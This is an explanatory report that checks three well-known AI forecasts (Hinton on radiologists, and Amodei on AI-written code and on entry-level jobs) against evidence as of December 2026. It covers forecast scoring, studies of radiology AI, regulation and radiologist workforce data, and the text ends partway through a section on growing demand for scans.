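# Three Confident AI Forecasts and What Happened: Radiologists, AI-Written Code and Entry-Level Jobs

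## What exactly was predicted, and what would count as coming true?

People often cite three forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and work when they argue about how fast AI will change employment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and Google, said that AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans, within five years or perhaps ten. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (office jobs open to people with little or no experience) within one to five years.

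By December 2026 AI had not displaced radiologists. The coding forecast had missed its date, though leading AI companies have since come close to having AI write 90 percent of their code. The jobs forecast runs until May 2030. People often quote these forecasts in a stronger form than the original, which can change whether a forecast counts as having come true.

### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton made his forecast on 27 October 2016 at a machine learning conference that Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-up companies, held at the Rotman School of Management in Toronto. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but not yet looked down, and said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, would "do better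 than radiologists" because it would get a lot more experience. Then he hedged: "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, has since posted a video, and the fullest transcription is in *Is the singularity near*, an essay by a mostly retired radiologist.

The length of the training helps explain that last remark. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic in 2024 listed four years of medical school after college, a preliminary year, four years of residency and one or two of fellowship. A student who entered medical school in autumn 2016 would finish in 2026 or 2027, around the later of Hinton's two dates.

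People began retelling the forecast almost at once. Synced's *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference* (2017), an attendee's account, reports that Hinton told students the jobs "will be gone by the next 5 years". The attendee took this for a joke Hinton often made, but Gans remembers "extraordinary confidence". On the same panel, Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer, joked that serious scientists do not give timelines.

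Some later writers left out Hinton's allowance that it might take ten years. The research paper *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* quotes only the five-year figure. So does *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of breast imaging, which also misquotes "completely obvious" as "self-evident". Others changed what Hinton said AI would do. *AI will bring doctors and machines together in radiology*, in the trade publication AuntMinnie, said he had predicted that AI would make the specialty "obsolete in five to 10 years". The resident in The New Republic quoted the ten-year hedge but still wrote, two years before the ten years were up, that Hinton had predicted the job "would be obsolete by now". Hinton kept the hedge when he repeated the forecast to Siddhartha Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*.

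Hinton has since changed the wording too. In May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong on timing but not on direction. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he recalled predicting that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" in about five years, and called it "a bad prediction". That is a harder test than the one he set in 2016, because a machine can do better than radiologists while radiologists go on reading scans. He also recalled making the prediction in a hospital lecture. He may have been thinking of an earlier talk, because he said at the 2016 conference that he had already made the same prediction at a hospital, where it "didn't go down too well".

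### Amodei on code

The Council on Foreign Relations' official transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), records the code forecast. On 10 March 2025 the think tank's president, Michael Froman, asked Amodei about jobs. Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". The programmer would still have to specify the program's purpose, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. Amodei thought human productivity would rise as long as such tasks remained. He expected AI to take them over eventually but gave no date.

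Three days later, Fortune reported the forecast in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025). The text kept "may", but according to the photo caption, Amodei said AI would be writing all code by the same time next year. The text also applied the 90 percent to all the code produced, although Amodei had not said whose code he meant. Fore also reported a lower forecast of 20 to 30 percent from IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna.

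Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei by what metric AI had almost mastered software engineering. Amodei answered that people had repeatedly misread him. They took him to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer software engineers, whereas a 90 percent share of lines was "a very weak criterion". He then listed the stages that lie between the two:

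1. AI writes 90 percent of the code.
2. AI writes all of it.
3. AI does 90 percent of engineers' tasks from end to end, including testing features, setting up computing environments and writing memos.
4. AI does all of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Demand for engineers falls by 90 percent.

He expected the fifth stage to come, and said that even the fourth would not put engineers out of work, since they could move to higher-level things. He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but nearly eleven months had passed. Counting from his mistaken date would make the forecast's deadline later.

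### Amodei on jobs

The jobs forecast comes from an interview that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column published on 28 May 2025. The reporters wrote that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20 percent "in the next one to five years". These are the reporters' words, paraphrasing Amodei. "Bloodbath", which became associated with the forecast, comes from their headline and narration and appears in none of their quotations from him.

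Fortune (2025) kept the "could" that day but gave the period as "within five years", dropping the early end of the range. In January 2026 Amodei changed the terms himself, writing in an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" over one to five years. "Will" is stronger than "could", but "disrupt" is much weaker than "wipe out", because an employer who redesigns a job has disrupted it. The next day Fortune (2026) reported a prediction that half of those jobs "will be eliminated", which combines the certainty of "will" with the job losses of "wipe out". In May 2026 Nick Lichtenberg (2026) retold the forecast in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, describing the jobs as "knowledge work".

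A July 2026 article was headlined *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The economist, Peter McCrory, had written that he and his colleagues did not see a significant impact of AI on the US labor market. That is evidence about mid-2026, when the forecast had almost four years left to run.

### The dates

A forecast window is the period within which the forecaster expects the event. Counted from the day each man spoke, the windows are these:

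| Forecast | Made | Window | On 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning does better than radiologists | 27 October 2016 | by 27 October 2021 | closed |
| The same, if "it might be ten years" | 27 October 2016 | by 27 October 2026 | closed |
| AI writes 90 percent of code | 10 March 2025 | 10 June to 10 September 2025 | closed |
| AI may write essentially all code | 10 March 2025 | by 10 March 2026 | closed |
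| AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 28 May 2025 | 28 May 2026 to 28 May 2030 | open |

A restated forecast is a new forecast with its own deadline, and it does not extend the old one. One to five years from Amodei's January 2026 essay would run to January 2031. The resident in The New Republic noted that Hinton said in 2023 that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, which means 2033 to 2038.

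### Four claims inside each forecast

Each forecast mixes four kinds of claims: what an AI system can do when tested (capability), whether and how much people use it in ordinary work (adoption), whether it does a task in place of a person (task takeover), and how many people hold the job (employment). A job consists of several tasks, so AI can take over one without eliminating the job.

An accurate AI system does not guarantee that hospitals will employ fewer radiologists. A hospital may decline to buy the system, or buy it and still have a radiologist check every scan. If AI makes reading scans cheaper, doctors may order more of them. Employment can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession.

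Hinton's sentence about doing better is a claim about capability. His advice to stop training people rests on the other three. Gans makes a similar distinction, saying that the prediction lay within Hinton's expertise while the advice depended on many factors outside it. But Gans states the prediction as AI performing the diagnostic task without human intervention, which goes beyond "do better". Amodei's code forecast is about adoption and AI taking over one task, and he said plainly that the programmer would stay. His jobs forecast is about employment and depends on all the earlier steps. In the sequence the Axios column describes, AI models match people at more and more tasks, business leaders see the savings, and companies stop opening jobs, then stop refilling them, then replace the workers they have.

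A forecast that requires several steps is less likely to come true than it seems. Suppose the first step, capability, has an 80 percent chance, and each of the three later steps has an 80 percent chance once the step before it has happened. The chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent.

### Turning the remarks into tests

A resolution criterion is the stated test for judging whether a forecast came true. None of the three forecasts came with one. "Do better than radiologists" could mean better at spotting one disease on chest X-rays or better on every case a radiology department handles. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* uses a more precise criterion that anyone can check. It takes one part of the examination that British radiologists must pass, in which a candidate has 35 minutes to report on 30 X-ray images and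 must get at least 27 right. But the examination has three parts, and this one involves no CT or MRI scans, so a pass would prove less than Hinton claimed.

In the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one reader proposed a broader test of whether deep learning could replace radiologists completely by November 2026, legal requirements aside. That date allows for the full ten years in Hinton's hedge, but the reader added the word "completely", and another participant objected that much of radiology is surgery guided by images.

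The most careful attempt to interpret the code forecast is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It charitably assumes that Amodei meant code at Anthropic, and says the forecast looks substantially worse if he meant all professional software engineering. It counts merged code, meaning code that a team has accepted into a shared codebase, and leaves out scripts that are run once and thrown away. Including those scripts would raise AI's share, because AI produces them easily.

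With choices of that sort written in, the forecasts might read:

- By 27 October 2026 (strict version: 2021), a deep-learning system makes fewer diagnostic errors than practising radiologists on the same representative month of scans from a general hospital.
- In at least one full month before 10 September 2025, AI writes 90 percent or more of the lines of code that Anthropic merges. (Broad version: that all US software companies merge.)
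- By 10 March 2026 the same share reaches 99 percent.
- In May 2030, US employers have at most half as many workers aged 22 to 25 in office and professional occupations as they would have had without AI, by a method of estimation that the judges name beforehand.
- US unemployment reaches 10 percent in at least one month before 28 May 2030.

The fourth is harder to check than a plain headcount, but a headcount would attribute to AI any fall caused by a recession or a small generation of young people. The fifth differs from the others because Axios joined two outcomes with "and", and one could happen without the other.

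### Scoring a forecast that has a probability

A criterion settles whether the event happened. How good the forecast was depends also on how sure the forecaster was, and the usual measure of that is the Brier score:

(p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 60 percent scores 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

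Squaring the error rewards honesty. If the true chance is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the score on average.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since unlikely events sometimes happen. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About seven in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70 percent likely happen. A forecaster can sensibly start from the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened in the past. If 2 in every 100 occupations had lost half their jobs within five years (an invented figure), a forecaster would start at 2 percent and adjust that number based on the evidence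 about AI. People can disagree about which past cases are similar, and so start from different numbers.

Amodei's "could" doesn't specify a probability. Someone who thinks the loss of half of those jobs has a 5 percent chance can say that it could happen, and so can someone who thinks it has a 60 percent chance. If it doesn't happen by May 2030, the first person scores 0.0025 and the second 0.36; if it does, they score about 0.90 and 0.16. The same sentence is therefore consistent with both a very good forecast and a poor one, and read strictly, neither outcome would prove it false. The "may" in the forecast about essentially all code has the same problem. Hinton's "completely obvious" sounds like a probability of 95 percent or more for five years, but he adds that it might be ten, which suggests he is less sure of five.

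The "three to six months" forecast came without a probability, so Redwood Research inferred one. It took the phrase to suggest even odds by about four and a half months, and so perhaps a 65 percent chance by six. A 65 percent forecast that fails gets a Brier score of 0.42, but the 65 percent is Redwood's guess.

Amodei has given probabilities at other times. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he put "maybe 70 or 80 percent" on the much broader claim that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. If that proves false, his forecast would score between 0.49 and 0.64. He gave Patel a 90 percent probability for similar abilities within ten years. Both forecasts can be scored once someone defines what it means to match a Nobel Prize winner.

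### What hit-or-miss scorecards lose

Public scorecards mostly don't use probabilities. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed eleven forecasts in September 2026 and had settled five, one as a hit and four as misses. It correctly states Hinton's claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but grades it on whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, as measured by headcount and demand. "Missed" is a sound grade for employment, but it doesn't show how well the software read scans, and the grading ignores the ten-year date. The 90 percent code forecast is also marked "missed", which doesn't show whether the event happened later or, if it did, how late.

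Even the measure can be disputed. A forum scorecard marks Dario Amodei's code forecast "False in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. A reader replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of an amount of code, and probably what Amodei meant. The reader has the stronger argument, since Amodei later spoke of lines.

Some graders use more verdicts than right and wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, has graded 69 of them as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent if partial hits count as half. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. Its verdicts include "on track", "wrong", "open" and "too early to grade", and it specifies in advance what evidence would reverse each one.

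## Can AI read medical scans better than radiologists?

Hinton's claim that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" is about capability, so it can be tested by giving software and radiologists the same scans and comparing their answers. By that test, the claim was mostly false in October 2021, when his five-year deadline passed. By late 2026, AI did better than most radiologists on some kinds of scans and about as well on others, but nobody had shown it doing better on everything a radiology department reads.

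### How an image-reading model is trained

Such software has usually been built as a convolutional neural network, which slides small numerical filters across an image. The early layers respond to edges and textures, and the later ones to larger shapes. The last layer produces a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the scan shows a condition such as pneumonia.

Developers start with thousands of scans that already carry a label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The label may come from a radiologist, from a biopsy, or from a program that searches old written reports. For each scan the training software calculates a penalty:

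−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the label is "pneumonia" and 0 if not, and p is the network's output. If the patient has pneumonia, the penalty is 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and 2.30 for an output of 0.1. The software then adjusts every filter slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Afterwards the developers test the network on scans they held back from training, and choose a threshold above which it raises an alert.

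Studies often report three measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test catches, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Lowering the threshold, the score above which a scan is flagged as diseased, raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

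Most tools answer one question about one kind of scan, mainly because each new disease needs its own labelled scans. Zhang Jianpeng, who builds cancer-detection models at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, said that each disease took two or three years of collecting cases, labelling, training and validation, and wondered whether a lifetime would be enough to cover them all. His comments appear in 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese news account whose title begins "Hinton was wrong!" Regulation also encourages narrow tools. As Mesko (2026) explains in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, most AI devices reach the US market by a streamlined route for products similar to existing ones, so a company has good reason to build a tool like those already sold, such as another detector of brain bleeds.

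A set of AI tools that each detect one finding doesn't replace a radiologist, and their false alarms add up. Suppose a hospital runs 14 of them on every abdominal scan, each with a specificity of 95 percent. If their errors are independent, the chance that a healthy patient's scan triggers no alert is 0.95^14, or 49 percent. About half of healthy patients would therefore set off at least one false alarm, which someone has to check. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, complains that detection tools can slow down radiologists, who have to work out which alerts are real.

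### The early results, and what happened at other hospitals

A year after Hinton spoke, a Stanford team published results that seemed to support his forecast. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 112,120 public chest X-rays and compared it with four radiologists on 420 more. The network's F1 score for pneumonia, which combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct, was 0.435, and the radiologists averaged 0.387. But the answers were judged against other radiologists' labels, and the four saw only a front view, without the patient history or earlier scans they would normally have.

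The Google study was stronger. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) tested a system on old mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 British women and 3,097 American women, using later diagnoses to establish who had cancer. The system reduced missed cancers by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 5.7 compared with the original American readings. The reductions were 2.7 and 1.2 points compared with the first reader in Britain, where two people read each mammogram. The system also outperformed all six radiologists in a separate test on 500 American cases.

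Hinton had expected deep learning to outperform radiologists because it would get more experience than any doctor. But models with a lot of experience at one hospital turned out to be less accurate at others. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.93 on new scans from those two places and 0.82 on scans from Indiana University.

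They also found a likely cause. A network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, using clues such as the metal markers that technicians put on the edge of the image. About 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore easily lower its training penalty by recognising the hospital, but this did not help it with X-rays from Indiana.

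In September 2021, a month before Hinton's five years were up, Freeman, Geppert and colleagues reviewed the evidence on breast screening in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*. The larger studies, which included the American half of Google's study, compared 36 AI systems with the decisions radiologists had actually made. Of these systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. The AI was more accurate in five small laboratory studies, but the reviewers rated those studies at high risk of bias.

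### Breast screening

The best evidence since then comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that procedure or one supported by AI, and excluded 19 of them from the analysis, according to HealthDay (2026). In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, according to Lund University. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

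| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Specificity | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

Screening found 29 percent more cancers in the AI group and required 44 percent less reading, according to the trial's interim reports cited in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Specificity was the same in both groups, so finding the extra cancers did not lead to many more false alarms.

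Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, so finding more cancers isn't always good. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which include the dangerous tumours that a screening method misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) defines interval cancers as those that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

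The rate was 12 percent lower with AI. A press release carried by ecancer attributes this reduction to AI, but the trial can't establish that, because the difference between about 82 cancers and 93 could easily be chance. The trial does show that the AI procedure was not meaningfully worse, which is what it was designed to test. The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the others may have been tumours that the next screening would have caught or that would never have caused trouble.

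MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram. An earlier study at a Stockholm hospital comes closest to testing Hinton's claim. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on 55,581 women whose mammograms were each assessed by two radiologists and an AI system. The two radiologists' flags led to 250 cancer diagnoses, and the AI's flags alone would have led to nearly as many, 246. Flags from one radiologist and the AI together led to 261. Radiologists still met to discuss every flagged case before calling a woman back, so the AI matched two radiologists at picking out cases for discussion, but the study didn't test it on the final decision.

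Results from routine screening in Germany support the same conclusion. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did so without calling back more women. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results when its final results came out, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

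### Chest X-rays and CT scans

Chest X-ray tools have improved since CheXNet, but they still raise too many false alarms. *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested four products on X-rays from 2,040 patients at Danish hospitals. The products were about as sensitive as the radiologists' reports for three common findings, including collapsed lung, but produced more false positives. They also performed worse when the abnormality was small or the patient had more than one.

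AI's clearest lead over radiologists is in detecting pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without injected contrast dye. These scans show the pancreas so poorly that doctors do not normally look for cancer there. In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) tested a DAMO Academy model called PANDA on such scans and found that its sensitivity was 34 percentage points higher than the average radiologist's. 新智元 reports that in records from 20,530 patients, PANDA found 31 lesions that doctors had missed. These patients had come in for other reasons, so the check required no additional scan.

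The most important result of 2026 for Hinton's claim is *RADAR*, a paper from the same institute that *Science* published on 18 September. It describes a single model that checks contrast-enhanced CT scans of the abdomen for 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures. Its developers avoided the labelling problem by training on the reports that radiologists had already written for more than 400,000 scans. Earlier attempts to do this with whole abdominal scans had worked badly because a small lesion is hard to detect among so many organs. RADAR's software divides the scan by organ, as a radiologist does, and matches each organ's image with the sentences about that organ. To check for a finding, it compares the image with two phrases, one describing the finding and the other its absence.

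RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 at the hospital where the team developed it and about 0.895 at eight others, 新智元 reports. That is a far smaller drop than the pneumonia network's in Indiana. On 27,267 emergency scans, a setting the developers had not specially trained it for, its AUC for 17 urgent conditions was 0.904. The team gave the same scans to 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals. RADAR was more accurate on average than all but three of them, who were senior radiologists.

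This is the closest published research has come to "do better than radiologists" on a broad task, and it appeared five weeks before the end of Hinton's ten years. It covers one part of the body and one type of scan. The comparison was a reading test on past cases, and no trial has yet followed patients to see whether they fare better. Other groups are building models of similar breadth, including Merlin. Its developers trained it on more than six million CT images, along with diagnosis codes and report text, and evaluated it on 752 tasks, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*.

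### General AI models on hard cases

People also show scans to chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose developers built them for general use. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) measures how well these models handle cases chosen to be difficult, of the sort that separate experts from beginners. In September 2025 radiologists got 83 percent right, trainees 45 percent, and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent. Two months later CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) put Google's new model at 51 percent. (CRASH Lab, at Ashoka University in India, runs the test.)

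In 2026 the lab replaced the test with RadLE 2.0, which has 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the results for 16 models. On accuracy alone, the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, had nearly caught up with the radiologists. But the main score also depends on confidence. Participants rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A confident answer earns full marks if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

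The maximum of 2,000 works out at 10 points a case. A model that answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 60 percent right gains 1,200 points and loses 800, for a total of 400. If it had answered "I don't know" to the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 1,200. Several models lost points by being confidently wrong, most of all those with downloadable weights and those that developers had trained specially for medicine. This is a real shortcoming, because a doctor who relies on a tool needs to know which of its answers to trust.

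These scores predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and the gap may have closed since. A small test outside radiology, on skin images, gives some reason to doubt that it has. In October 2026 the dermatologist Magnus Lynch gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 images of 200 skin lesions, and each model named the right diagnosis for 42 percent of them. A convolutional network of a type that Google published in 2015, which Lynch had trained further on skin images for about twenty minutes, got 62 percent right (Lynch, 2026, *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*). A specialised model may still be the better choice for reading medical images.

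### Radiologists working with AI

If software and radiologists make different mistakes, the two together should beat either alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by having about 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Seeing the history improved their diagnoses, but seeing the AI's predictions did not on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and made diagnoses worse when it was uncertain.

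The paper traces this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both opinions came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each start from even odds and arrive at odds of 4 to 1 that a patient has pneumonia. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If both are responding to the same shadow on the X-ray, the second opinion adds nothing and the odds remain 4 to 1, or 80 percent. It is hard for anyone to work out where a given case lies between these two extremes. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to assign a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

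Other radiologists trust the software too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 20 percent correctly and very experienced ones 45 percent.

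More recent results are better. In the RADAR study, AI assistance raised the 26 radiologists' sensitivity by about 10 percent, and 新智元 reports that it cut their average reading time by 30.7 percent. One explanation for the difference is that the software was more accurate than nearly all of them, so deferring to it usually helped. MASAI used the software mainly to decide how many people should look at a scan, which partly avoids the problem.

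Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the hospital that helped develop RADAR, worries about doctors getting used to it. With AI, her junior colleagues can write reports close to a senior doctor's standard, but without it their work returns to a junior's standard. She wants doctors to reach their own conclusion before they look at the AI's. Some evidence for her concern comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The Decoder cites a Polish observational study in which doctors who regularly used AI found growths in 22.4 percent of examinations without it, down from 28.4 percent.

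### What regulators allow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries as of the 4 September 2026 update, 76 percent of them in radiology. That is about 1,230 radiology tools. The last exact figure for radiology was 1,104, at the end of 2025.

The number is weak evidence of whether AI outperforms radiologists, because many entries are for software that sharpens images or measures organs and diagnoses nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the 691 devices in one analysis that IntuitionLabs cites had reported a randomised trial. The newest products are broader than the old single-finding tools but still assist a radiologist. One that the FDA cleared in September marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears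 Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Another alerts staff to urgent CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026).

Software that drafts the written report is at an earlier stage. The FDA gave a "breakthrough device" designation to Aidoc's tool for chest X-rays in June 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and to a rival tool from Harrison.ai in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company faster access to reviewers, but doesn't let it sell the product. In August the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI.

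Europe has gone further and lets a few systems report scans that no doctor has read. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European safety certificate for ChestLink, which issues reports on chest X-rays that show no abnormality. Constantin's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (2026) reports that the Berlin company Vara, whose software the German screening sites had used, got the first such certificate for mammograms in September 2026. Vara estimates that about 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal, so in principle its software could spare radiologists a lot of reading. However, the certificate covers only the clearly normal ones, and Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026) explains that everything else still goes to at least one radiologist. Neither system can therefore diagnose a disease on its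 own.

### Better, level or behind

| Scan and task | AI against radiologists in 2021 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms: picking out possible cancers | Behind in most large studies; ahead in Google's | Level with two radiologists |
| CT without contrast: finding pancreatic cancer | No strong evidence | Better |
| Chest X-rays: detecting one common finding | Level in some tests, unreliable at new hospitals | About as sensitive, with more false alarms |
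| CT of the abdomen with contrast: 146 findings | Behind; no system covered the range | Better than most radiologists, behind the best |
| Hard cases of many kinds, read by general AI models | Behind; no usable models | Close on accuracy, behind on knowing when to abstain |
| All the scans of a general hospital | Behind | Not shown to be level |

The 2026 entry for chest X-rays is based on products from 2023, and newer ones may be better. By the earlier of Hinton's two dates, his claim holds only if you count the Google study and ignore the rest. By the later date, it holds for several important tasks, including one that takes a senior radiologist 20 to 30 minutes per scan. The claim fails the test of a representative month of scans from a general hospital, because no published comparison shows AI passing that test.

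## Why has demand for radiologists grown?

AI became much better at reading scans during the ten years covered by Hinton's forecast, but at the end of that decade American hospitals were trying to hire more radiologists than they could find. Doctors had ordered more scans, and the rules on approval, insurance and payment kept a radiologist responsible for nearly all of them.

### The American workforce

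A Yale team found that the number of practising radiologists in the United States rose 12 percent between 2010 and 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The population grew almost as fast, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology, citing its Neiman Health Policy Institute, reports a faster rise of 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023.

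| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| New residency places a year | 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) |
| Average pay | about $350,000 (2015) | $571,000 (2025) |
| Caseload, with 2018 as 100 | 100 (2018) | 125 (early 2025) |
| Radiologists who call their workplace understaffed | 67 percent (2022) | 69 percent (2023) |

The latest pay and caseload figures come from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). The 2015 pay figure is calculated from a comparison in Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, first published in Works in Progress. The last row comes from Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*.

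Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, roughly five times the number of radiology residency places offered in a year. About a fifth of the jobs had been advertised for more than 60 days.

Part of the shortage comes from radiologists leaving. The ACR reports that 1.1 percent of them left the workforce in 2014 and 2.5 percent in 2022. In a workforce of 38,000, those rates equal about 420 and 950 departures a year. The extra 530 departures exceed the 359 places that residency programmes added between 2010 and 2025. The cause is uncertain, though the ACR suggests burnout.

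### More scans per person

The caseload rose by a quarter in about seven years, much faster than the population grew. Ageing explains some of the difference, since older people need more imaging, but doctors also order more scans for each patient. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce survey* say the number of examinations per patient "has exploded".

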